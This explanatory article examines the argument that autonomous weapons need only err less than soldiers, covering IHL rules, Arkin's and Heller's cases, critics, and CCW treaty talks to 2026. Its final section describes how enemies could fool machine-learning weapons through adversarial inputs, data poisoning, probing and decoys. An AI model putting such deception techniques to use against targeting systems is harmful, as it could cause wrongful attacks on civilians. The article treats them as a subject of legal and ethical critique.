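# The "humans also err" argument for autonomous weapons and its critics

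## Background: autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the shape of the argument

The "humans also err" argument defends autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Its proponents accept that these weapons will sometimes kill the wrong person. They argue that soldiers also do so, because of fatigue, fear and prejudice, and that a machine need only make fewer such mistakes than the soldiers who would otherwise fight. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller have defended well-known versions of the argument. Some critics doubt that machines will do better in a real war, and others deny that counting mistakes could settle the matter. Governments have spent more than a decade at the United Nations discussing whether to restrict the weapons by treaty.

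### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on what happens after activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how the weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

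The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a UN body that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), uses much the same test. Its draft definition in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if an operator has set the parameters of the target beforehand. Artificial intelligence is not a requirement, and under the ICRC's definition even a landmine qualifies as a very crude autonomous weapon.

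A warship's close-in weapon system is one of the less disputed autonomous weapons. Its radar tracks an incoming missile and a rapid-firing gun shoots at it within seconds, faster than a sailor could aim. Few civilian objects near a warship move like a missile, and an operator watches and can stop the firing.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. In an autonomous mode, it circles over an area until its sensors find something that matches a target profile, such as a military truck, and then dives. Other trucks may drive through the area between activation and the strike. Only some loitering munitions work this way. If an operator picks the truck on a screen and the munition only locks on and follows it, the weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

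Current use is closer to the example of the ship's gun. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the exception, and states restricted and then widely banned them because of the harm they did. But militaries are increasingly investing in autonomous weapons for more types of target and more situations. The comparison with soldiers matters most for these newer uses, because a soldier or drone pilot could decide which truck to hit, while no sailor could do the close-in gun's job by hand.

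A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Lavender, the Israeli software that reportedly listed suspected militants in Gaza for officers to approve, is an example. Such software creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even then, the software's errors harm someone only if a person decides to attack, however hastily.

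### Three rules in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of the standards by which people judge soldiers and machines come from three of its rules.

The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, but not on civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck can become one through its use. If an army requisitions the truck to carry soldiers to the front, the enemy may attack it only while that use lasts. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

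A person's status under the laws of war can change within seconds, as when a soldier surrenders or collapses from a wound and gains protection from attack. States have never agreed on a single signal of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. These judgements are hard for soldiers too, which is part of the case for comparing machines with humans.

Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an army truck is parked against an occupied block of flats. The truck is a lawful target, but a bomb that would bring down the flats would almost certainly cause excessive harm. The same strike on an empty road would not have this problem. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, including indirect harm, rather than the harm that actually results.

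Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. They have to check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn it would be unlawful. If tanks use a bridge that farmers cross by day, a commander who can attack it at night without losing the military advantage should do so.

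The laws of war are harder to apply when nobody picks the particular target. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgements in advance. In the ICRC's view, that person must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere and at any time the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. It campaigns for a treaty and reads the law strictly, but the difficulty of judging strikes in advance follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

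### Two kinds of error

A wrongful attack is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, or a false positive in statistical terms. A missed target is a lawful target that the soldier or machine failed to recognise, or a false negative. An enemy who goes unrecognised may go on to kill, but only wrongful attacks breach the rule of distinction, because IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them.

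A single figure for "accuracy" adds the two errors together. In an invented example of 100 encounters, 20 are with lawful targets and 80 are with people or objects that nobody may attack.

| | Lawful targets attacked | Missed targets | Wrongful attacks | Correctly left alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 19 | 1 | 9 | 71 | 90% |
| Machine B | 11 | 9 | 1 | 79 | 90% |
| A machine that never fires | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% |

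Machines A and B have the same accuracy, but nine of A's 28 attacks are wrongful, compared with one of B's 12. Accuracy also depends on the mix of encounters. If only two of the 100 were lawful targets, the machine that never fires would be 98 per cent accurate. An accuracy figure from a test range is therefore a poor guide to civilian risk unless the testers also report which errors occurred and how many lawful targets were in the test.

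Lawyers disagree on whether a weapon that strikes several times has made several attacks or one. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. Error rates per strike and per mission differ, so a claim that machines err less often than soldiers has to use the same measure for both. Neither rate measures proportionality, because a machine that never mistook a civilian for a combatant could still destroy a block of flats when striking a truck beside it.

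### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Soldiers commit wrongful attacks at some rate.
2. Machines can have a lower rate.
3. The amount of wrongful harm decides whether the use of a weapon is acceptable.
4. So armed forces may use the machines.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is a factual claim, and a fairly modest one as worded, since it requires only that some machine could do better in some setting. Applying it to a particular weapon in a particular war requires much more evidence. The third premise is a moral claim, so no field test could establish it.

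People also draw conclusions of different strength from the same comparison. The weakest is that error alone is no objection to autonomous weapons. If soldiers make mistakes too, an example of a machine killing a civilian does not show that the machine is unacceptable. This conclusion needs little more than the first premise, and someone could accept it and still oppose them on other grounds.

The conclusion in step 4, that machines are permissible, depends on all three premises. Some defenders go further and hold that machines are obligatory, so that a commander does wrong by sending soldiers when an available machine would kill fewer civilians. This view has some legal support, because the duty to take precautions already requires attackers to choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm. But the commander would have to know before the attack that the machine would do better in those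 conditions. The machine would also have to be the best option available, and a soldier working with a machine's help might do better than either alone.

The main groups of critics attack different steps:

- Those who expect an enemy to deceive the machine attack premise 2. They argue that a low error rate in benign conditions, where nobody is deliberately trying to cause the error, may not last in adversarial conditions, where an opponent chooses inputs in order to cause it.
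- Those who worry about rare disasters attack the move from a lower rate to less harm, since a shared fault, one flaw present in every copy of a system, can make many copies fail together.
- Those who fear an accountability gap, in which unlawful harm is done and no person can fairly be held responsible, attack premise 3.
- Those who reject any comparison between soldiers and machines also attack premise 3, on the ground that a machine should not make the choice to kill at all.

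Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, expressed the last of these positions to NPR in *Killer robots* (2026). Hinds objected to an algorithm determining who lives and dies, and said, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." If Hinds is right, a lower error rate does not answer the objection.

The ICRC also contests the optimism behind premise 2. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it notes that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision and humanity, but argues that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought civilians widespread devastation. This is a fair warning about such promises but weak evidence against premise 2, because people still control most of the drones now killing civilians, and an army with precise weapons can choose to use them very destructively.

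### Where the diplomacy stands

The CCW is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons, including blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped it would open formal negotiations.

The GGE had drafted elements of an agreement, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. The July draft would prohibit uses in which the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It would also require human judgement and control, realistic testing, and target selection that is "adequately" predictable and reliable. The word "adequately" leaves open the benchmark, the standard of performance for judging the weapon, which could be that of an average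 soldier or far higher. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all others to military objectives by nature. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Support for a binding treaty was narrower. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*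 gives a count reached during the conference. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The GGE will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

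Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents of a treaty mandate. Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that IHL already governs the weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR, proposed a five-year period for discussing them. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

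The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted it and renewed its call for binding rules. Its stated aim is to preserve meaningful human control. Governments and campaigners define this phrase differently, but every definition requires people to keep real control over each use of force.

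## The case for judging machines against real soldiers

### Arkin's robot without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an early and influential case that machines could behave better in war than people do. He set it out in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and condensed it a year later. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), does not expect robots to behave perfectly. He expects them to keep the laws of war more often than soldiers, for six reasons:

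- A robot does not have to protect itself. When it cannot tell what it is looking at, it can hold its fire and risk destruction, where a soldier might shoot first.
- Sensors such as wall-penetrating radar will eventually observe a battlefield better than human eyes and ears can.
- Designers can leave out the fear, anger and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement.
- A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.
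- It can combine information from many sources before it fires, far faster than a person could.
- In a mixed team, it could watch for violations by soldiers and report them, and its presence might deter some.

Several of these advantages do not require a machine to choose its own targets. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, better sensors can feed an operator's screen, and a camera can record abuses without being attached to a weapon. Autonomy itself adds speed and removes the angry or frightened person from the decision to fire. Arkin points out that drone crews have also wrongly killed civilians, so moving people out of danger has not been enough to prevent such deaths.

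Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war in such conditions, even with training.

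These figures mostly concern misconduct rather than mistaken identity. A machine without anger will not kick a prisoner, but it may still be unable to tell a farmer from a fighter. Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians, including ethnic cleansing, revenge, profit and forcing a population to obey, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. Some of these motives belong to governments and commanders rather than to individual soldiers. A government that wants to drive out a population could program its machines to help, with no risk that they would refuse.

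Arkin proposed building the law into the robot to guard against both unlawful orders and unlawful impulses. His design puts a software check, which he called an "ethical governor", between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. Programmers would translate the laws of war into logical rules that a computer can apply in real time, and the software would block any use of force that broke them. He also wanted the robot to adapt its own constraints after violating a rule. His laboratory built a prototype and tested it in simulation.

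Such a check can only be as good as the information it receives. If the sensors label a shepherd's stick as a rifle, the rule against attacking civilians will not stop the shot. Arkin acknowledges this, listing telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining", along with putting the law into a form that machines can use and making clear who is responsible.

A few years later, Arkin was more explicit about the limits. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes his laboratory's work as baby steps and says that robots will outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily". He expects this to happen in narrow, closely defined situations, with robots working as adjuncts to soldiers, and in wars between states rather than counterinsurgency, where fighters often wear no uniform. He considers an outright ban premature but supports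 a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. This is much more cautious than the slogan that robots will be more humane than people, and those who cite Arkin to support using such weapons against insurgents go beyond what he claimed.

### The American list of humanitarian benefits

The United States made a related case at the UN talks. Its working paper for the GGE, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), claims five benefits and bases its case on weapons and software that armed forces already had or were developing. It also argues that armies have their own reasons to be precise, because indiscriminate force wastes ammunition and destroys things that someone will later have to rebuild.

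| Claimed benefit | Examples in the paper | Does the machine choose what to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that disarm or destroy themselves | Mines that deactivate; anti-aircraft shells that self-destruct if they miss | No, the feature limits harm from a weapon already in use |
| Better awareness of civilians | AI that searches hours of surveillance video | No, it informs analysts and commanders |
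| Better forecasts of a strike's effects | Software that estimates civilian harm in minutes | No, it helps planners |
| Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets | AMRAAM air-to-air missile; Small Diameter Bomb II; CBU-105 cluster bomb | In some cases |
| Less need to fire at once in self-defence | Scout robots; Boomerang gunfire detector; C-RAM gun against rockets and mortar shells | C-RAM does, against incoming munitions |

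Most of the examples are not autonomous weapons. The AMRAAM missile uses its own radar to steer towards an aircraft that a person intends to hit. The paper's best story is about the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People chose the bridge as the target, and laser guidance improved their aim. The CBU-105 comes closer to being autonomous, because it scatters submunitions that use sensors to find and attack tanks and other armoured vehicles.

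The paper therefore gives good reason to think that automation can make attacks more accurate. But it does not compare how often soldiers and machines mistake a civilian for a combatant, which is a separate matter from how accurately they aim. The paper praises a small missile meant to land within a metre of its intended target, but if that target is the wrong house, the missile's precision makes it more likely that the family inside will be killed.

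The paper's section on self-defence is the most useful for comparing machines with soldiers. Troops under fire have little time to take precautions, so the paper proposes sending robots ahead of patrols and shooting down incoming mortar shells, which gives a commander time to consider a response. This applies Arkin's point about self-preservation to a whole unit. Remotely controlled robots would again provide much of the benefit. The paper ends by urging states not to "stigmatize or ban" the technologies.

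### Heller and the idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller is a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. His paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller also says that the law requires less insight into other people's minds than critics suppose, and that real soldiers have less of it.

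Heller points out that applying the legal principle of distinction often depends on visible facts. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier who wants to surrender remains a lawful target until he shows it, for example by raising his hands. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, often through visible acts such as firing at troops or carrying ammunition to the front line. Heller concludes that much of distinction consists of recognising objects and gestures, which machines can learn to do.

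This is persuasive for tanks and uniforms but less so for surrender, which has no single agreed signal. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to give any signal. Heller also accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality, but he replies that soldiers have no reliable method for judging it either, and that more precise weapons will leave fewer difficult cases.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a human would understand the scene, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that if the guns are obviously toys, the task is object recognition. If the mother shouts at the children to stop playing, the task is understanding speech, and a machine might be able to interpret her language when the soldier cannot.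 But Heller grants that a person would be better at recognising play if the guns look real and the mother says nothing clear.

Heller then makes the soldier more realistic by imagining a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend killed. There is fighting all around, and the boys are 15. To spare them, he must read the mother's face as frightened rather than angry, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are no threat and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to fail at one of these steps, though a rested soldier in a quiet street might manage them all.

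Psychologists have studied several ways a soldier might fail. Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed participants black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants needed less certainty that a man was armed before shooting if he was black. Kevin Fleming and colleagues ran a similar experiment with American military cadets, who more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole found that holding a gun made students more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

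Fatigue and fear worsen human judgment. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another study, simulated combat stress, with little sleep, extreme weather and hard exertion, reduced the mental performance of experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs by more than alcohol intoxication would have. When researchers in a third study made police officers anxious, the officers shot at surrendering suspects about one time in five.

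Heller also describes errors of belief, such as people's tendency to notice whatever supports a theory they have already formed. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system, for example, judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received the information. He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had taken the aircraft for an attacker, and the crew overlooked their own computer system's indication that it was climbing rather than descending. The system's data were correct, but it does not follow that the system would have held fire on its own.

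Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, has suggested spending the money on better ethical training for soldiers instead. Heller answers that warnings, feedback and instruction have done little to remove these biases, and that the techniques that do help take time soldiers don't have in combat. In one simulation of a ship's air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

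This evidence refutes the idealised picture of the soldier, but it does not establish that a machine would do better, because hardly any of these experiments gave a machine the same task. The experiments also show the direction of stress's effect on people more clearly than how often soldiers make such mistakes in war, since the error rate of students pressing buttons in a laboratory is a poor guide to that of an infantry platoon.

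Some human errors will also pass into the machine. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model in the same location, and the operators ignored signs that they had the wrong car. An autonomous weapon with that car as its target profile could have made the same mistake without any bias of its own. Heller expects fewer errors from people who program and activate weapons, because they can think before the battle starts, but the mistaken expectation in Kabul also formed before the strike.

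### A test for each situation

In 2025, Heller answered three critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (writing together) and Marta Bo, who had accused him of too much faith in technology. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he replies that his argument does not depend on machines reaching any fixed standard. Under the relational test he proposes, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that it passes.

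Heller thinks machines may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close fighting in dense cities this "may be decades from now – and perhaps never". He was more hopeful in 2023, when he predicted that accurate targeting would eventually give machines a significant advantage in judging proportionality even in close-up urban combat. His newer position is easier to defend, but it does not yet favor machines in the places where many civilians are most exposed.

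The best feature of the test is that it puts the burden of proof on the state. An army may use a weapon only if the state has shown that it passes, not because it is predicted to. Heller says that if machines never comply better than soldiers, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. His forecast that they will comply better "one day" has no deadline, so no particular failure could refute it. Evidence could, however, disprove a claim that a given weapon passes the test in a given setting.

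The burden of proof may be heavier than Heller allows. Bo objects that there are no good statistics on human errors in targeting, so nobody can say whether a machine does better. Heller calls this a legitimate concern but thinks that psychological experiments and records of soldiers' marksmanship provide enough evidence. But if the state has to prove its case, it cannot show that a robot would shoot fewer civilians at checkpoints without knowing how often its own troops do so. Applied strictly, the relational test would rule out autonomous weapons in many situations until armies had studied their soldiers much more closely.

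It also matters who examines the proof. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Heller insists that states must not hand this task to the companies that sell the weapons. But the state that wants the weapon then judges its own evidence, and his test names no outside body that could disagree.

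The critics also doubt that testing can supply the evidence, since test data may not resemble the next battle. Heller responds that the same is true of training soldiers, that a machine can rehearse far more situations than a soldier, and that no exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of death. This reply is strong on fear but weaker on realism in general, because smoke, dust and unfamiliar surroundings can impair a machine's sensing even if noise and exhaustion do not affect it. An opponent will also try to make the battle differ from the test.

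### Is it wrong to refuse the safer weapon?

Arkin suggests that it may be morally imperative to use machines that would reduce civilian casualties. Heller finds a legal duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. In his reading, a state that could reduce civilian casualties by sending an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers would have to do so.

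The philosopher Vincent Müller turns this into an argument against a ban. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), he expects the weapons to reduce deaths and war crimes, since robots do not rape or take revenge and can wait to be fired on before they fire. He writes that states could stop developing them, but questions whether that would be right "given that they seem to save lives". Much of his argument depends on whether they would save lives, but he gives no error rates and accepts that machines will find it very difficult for some time to tell combatants from civilians. He also notes that robots commit no deliberate war crimes "unless programmed to do so", and Arkin's list of motives makes that exception important.

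Simpson and Müller (2015) give a stricter version of the argument in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. They ask whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, rather than relying on adding up lives. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a one in 500,000 chance of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
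| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Burden on a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject placing the burden on a minority, which saves more lives than the equal reduction but multiplies the risk to a million people by five for the benefit of everyone else. They compare autonomous weapons to the unequal reduction, which makes everyone safer but benefits some people more than others. The attacker's soldiers leave the battlefield and face no risk, while civilians on the other side face less risk than they would have from an all-human army.

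The argument depends on comparing autonomous weapons with the danger that soldiers already pose to civilians in a war zone, rather than with the safety of peacetime. Simpson and Müller liken the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam may burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but it is still good for them if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

This reasoning leads to two conditions. A force with autonomous weapons must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The second condition is much stricter than Heller's test. A robot that made slightly fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers would pass Heller's test, but Simpson and Müller would reject it if engineers could build a safer one.

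Simpson and Müller's conditions must also be applied carefully, because civilians do not all face the same risk. Suppose soldiers mistakenly kill people throughout a town, while a machine mistakenly kills mainly those who drive the same type of pickup as the local militia. The machine might kill fewer people in total and still put those drivers in more danger than before. That resembles the policy of burdening a minority, which Simpson and Müller reject. A fair comparison would have to show that no identifiable group of civilians ends up worse off.

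Simpson and Müller present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open whether the weapons would make war too easy to start. Müller accepts that autonomous weapons raise the probability of war in the short run but doubts that they will in the long run. Heller considers the risk of easier wars the most persuasive objection. Voters dislike both losing their own soldiers and killing foreign civilians, so a weapon that reduced both kinds of death could remove two restraints on war. Heller correctly adds that other precise or long-range weapons have had the same effect, but that does not make the effect harmless.

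The duty to use the safer weapon is therefore strongest for a commander in a war already under way, who must make an attack and knows that a machine would endanger fewer civilians. A government negotiating a treaty must also consider wars that might not otherwise happen, and what other armies would do with the same technology. Müller himself says that the consequences would be bad if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain. A ban on the whole class might still protect more people, even though it may be wrong to refuse a safer weapon for a particular attack.

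Not everyone who believes in a duty to use safer weapons extends it to autonomous ones. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft because they should not expose their own troops to unnecessary risk. But he opposes drones that attack without a person's decision, saying in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." These views are consistent because he treats reducing risk as one obligation among others.

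### From one situation to general use

By Heller's own standard, a machine's success in one situation does not justify using it in another. Suppose soldiers make three wrongful attacks per 100 in open desert and five per 100 in villages, while a machine makes one per 100 in the desert and eight per 100 in villages. The machine's better record in the desert would not justify using it in villages.

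| Where the 1,000 attacks take place | Wrongful attacks by soldiers | Wrongful attacks by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in the desert, 100 in villages | 32 | 17 |
| 100 in the desert, 900 in villages | 48 | 73 |

In the desert war, a defence ministry could truthfully say that the machine makes about half as many wrongful attacks overall as soldiers do. But in the villages the machine does worse than soldiers. An army that used the machine in the desert and soldiers in the villages would make only 14 wrongful attacks. If the enemy retreated into the villages and the army kept using the machine because of its good average, the machine would kill more innocent people than soldiers would have.

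Someone also has to decide what counts as a situation. "Naval combat" is too broad, because an empty stretch of ocean differs greatly from a strait full of fishing boats. A very narrow description, such as a particular strait at night in winter, may leave no data for comparing soldiers and machines. Conditions can also change after the weapon is activated. Simpson and Müller give the plausible example of a weapon that patrols a border and attacks only tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They also suggest one that hunts pickups with mounted guns in areas where an armed group operates. The case for the second weapon is much more fragile, because the weapon must distinguish a gun from ordinary cargo and the group must keep using the same kind of vehicle.

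When machines are compared with soldiers in a well-defined situation, critics who object to the harm machines cause cannot base their case on machine error alone. They must argue that the machines would cause more harm than soldiers, either in the attack itself or through their wider effects.

The comparison does not show that matching soldiers is good enough. The worse soldiers perform in Heller's evidence, the less a machine has to do to match them. If exhausted troops perform worse than drunk people, a robot could do better than those troops and still be dangerous. Heller says that most critics who argue from consequences already accept his standard, but one of the passages he cites describes a machine that respects the law at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier", which is a higher standard than matching exhausted troops.

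## The objection that a thinking enemy changes the comparison

Heller's relational test requires measuring how often soldiers and machines carry out wrongful attacks in a particular situation. The result will be misleading if the enemy can change the situation afterwards. An opponent can study a machine, work out what confuses it and create those conditions more often. Critics who raise this objection accept the comparison between soldiers and machines but dispute the figures used in it.

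### What a measured error rate leaves out

An error rate depends on the mix of situations behind it, as the example of the desert and the villages showed. With most technologies, engineers can estimate the right mix from experience. Fog, for example, does not become more common at an airport because it makes landing harder. But an enemy who learns that smoke causes the machine to make errors can light fires, and the better they work, the more reason the enemy has to light them. The machine's average error rate then matters less than its performance in the worst conditions the enemy has the means to create.

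An enemy who retreats from the desert into villages is choosing a setting in which the army could have tested the weapon. The enemy can also use deception to create situations that nobody thought to test, such as a painted pattern on a roof or a heater that imitates a tank's engine.

The records being compared may also come from different conditions. Soldiers' records in real wars reflect the tricks that real enemies played on them, while a machine's record from a test range reflects only the tricks its testers tried. Comparing the two makes the machine look better than it is, even if both figures are accurate.

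*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that laboratory results alone cannot establish a weapon's reliability, because reliability depends on who uses the weapon and in what context. It also rejects direct comparisons between human and machine reliability. This rejection is too broad when soldiers and machines face the same task against the same opponent, but hardly any published comparison meets that condition.

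### The argument from deceptive inputs

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, apply this worry to weapons that rely on machine learning. A neural network trained on images learns to match patterns in the pixels with labels, and those patterns may not be the features that people look for. Someone who finds the patterns can alter an object slightly, so that a person sees no important difference but the network mislabels it. In experiments, researchers made networks classify turtles as rifles and school buses as ostriches. An enemy could do the same on a battlefield, causing friendly fire or violations of IHL.

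Besides altering what the sensors detect, an enemy could "poison" the machine by corrupting the data from which it learns. He could also probe a finished system for information about its training data, then use what he finds to design a better trick. Wilson and Donnelly (2026) likewise list spoofed sensors and poisoned data among the new vulnerabilities that neural networks create in autonomous drones.

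This differs from hacking in the ordinary sense. *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?*, a legal article on countermeasures against military AI, distinguishes a hacker who takes over a weapon from a person whose patterned sunglasses make it misclassify what it sees. The hacker becomes the weapon's controller and must obey the rules on attacks, whereas the wearer never touches the weapon, and its own software makes the error.

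Amoroso and colleagues do not deny that machines might one day make fewer errors on average than competent, conscientious soldiers. But they argue that such a machine could still make disastrous errors when conditions differ from those its designers assumed, and they want a human operator as a "fail-safe" against such errors.

Amoroso and colleagues say that the small alterations that fool a network would never make a human operator mistake a bus for an ostrich. If so, an enemy can raise the machine's error rate while leaving the soldier's almost unchanged, and error rates measured without enemy interference would not reveal this risk. This objection is stronger than the claim that machines could make disastrous errors, because soldiers make them too.

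They also argue that this has a legal consequence. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon might meet that standard in every test and then abruptly fail it when an enemy finds a trick that works. This is a problem for a commander who must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike will be lawful.

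Two of the three returned to the argument with a new co-author in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), applying it to decision-support systems, including software that might warn of a nuclear attack. They point out that a system's tested accuracy does not show what it will do in a single case, and that experiments with deceptive inputs expose perceptual mistakes that people would easily avoid. Officers would therefore have to check a warning of incoming missiles, which could use up the time the software had saved.

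The later paper is more cautious about the human fail-safe, because automation bias may lead people to accept the machine's mistake. But it keeps the relevant premise that some inputs fool machines and not people.

### Hiding targets and provoking attacks

A weapon that misclassified a school bus as an ostrich would presumably not attack it. An enemy would gain more by putting such a pattern on an armoured vehicle, which the weapon would then ignore. The turtle that a network classified as a rifle is more worrying, because the same error could make a harmless person a target.

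An enemy can hide lawful targets so that the attacker misses them. Armies have always used camouflage for this purpose, and a machine that fails to detect camouflaged targets has less military value. The failure may get the attacker's soldiers killed, but it does not refute the claim that machines would kill fewer civilians.

An enemy can trick an army into attacking the wrong people or objects. An armed group might want a massacre that turns the population against a foreign army, or want the army's weapons to hit a rival community. Such deception matters to the humanitarian claim because it adds to the deaths that autonomous weapons are supposed to prevent.

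Friendly fire lies somewhere between the two. It kills people the army never meant to attack, though they are its own soldiers rather than civilians. Almost any enemy would like to cause it, whereas many would not want to endanger civilians, especially their own. Armies also have strong reasons to notice and prevent friendly fire, but they may be slower to discover that a machine has killed civilians in a place their troops never visit.

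Hiding can still harm civilians indirectly. Heller quotes a simplified targeting rule from Tim McFarland's book on autonomous weapons, under which the machine fires if an image matches its database with a probability above 95 per cent. If camouflage lowers the match probability for real tanks to 85 per cent, the army may lower the threshold to 80 per cent to detect them again. The machine will then also fire at more tractors. Soldiers make a similar adjustment. Heller describes a soldier who survives an ambush by someone with a rifle under civilian robes and becomes quicker to suspect the next person in robes.

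A machine that mistakes a wooden tank for a real one wastes a missile if the decoy is in an empty field, but may kill a family if the decoy is beside their house. The mistake is the same in both places, so a test that counted only wasted missiles would not measure the difference in harm.

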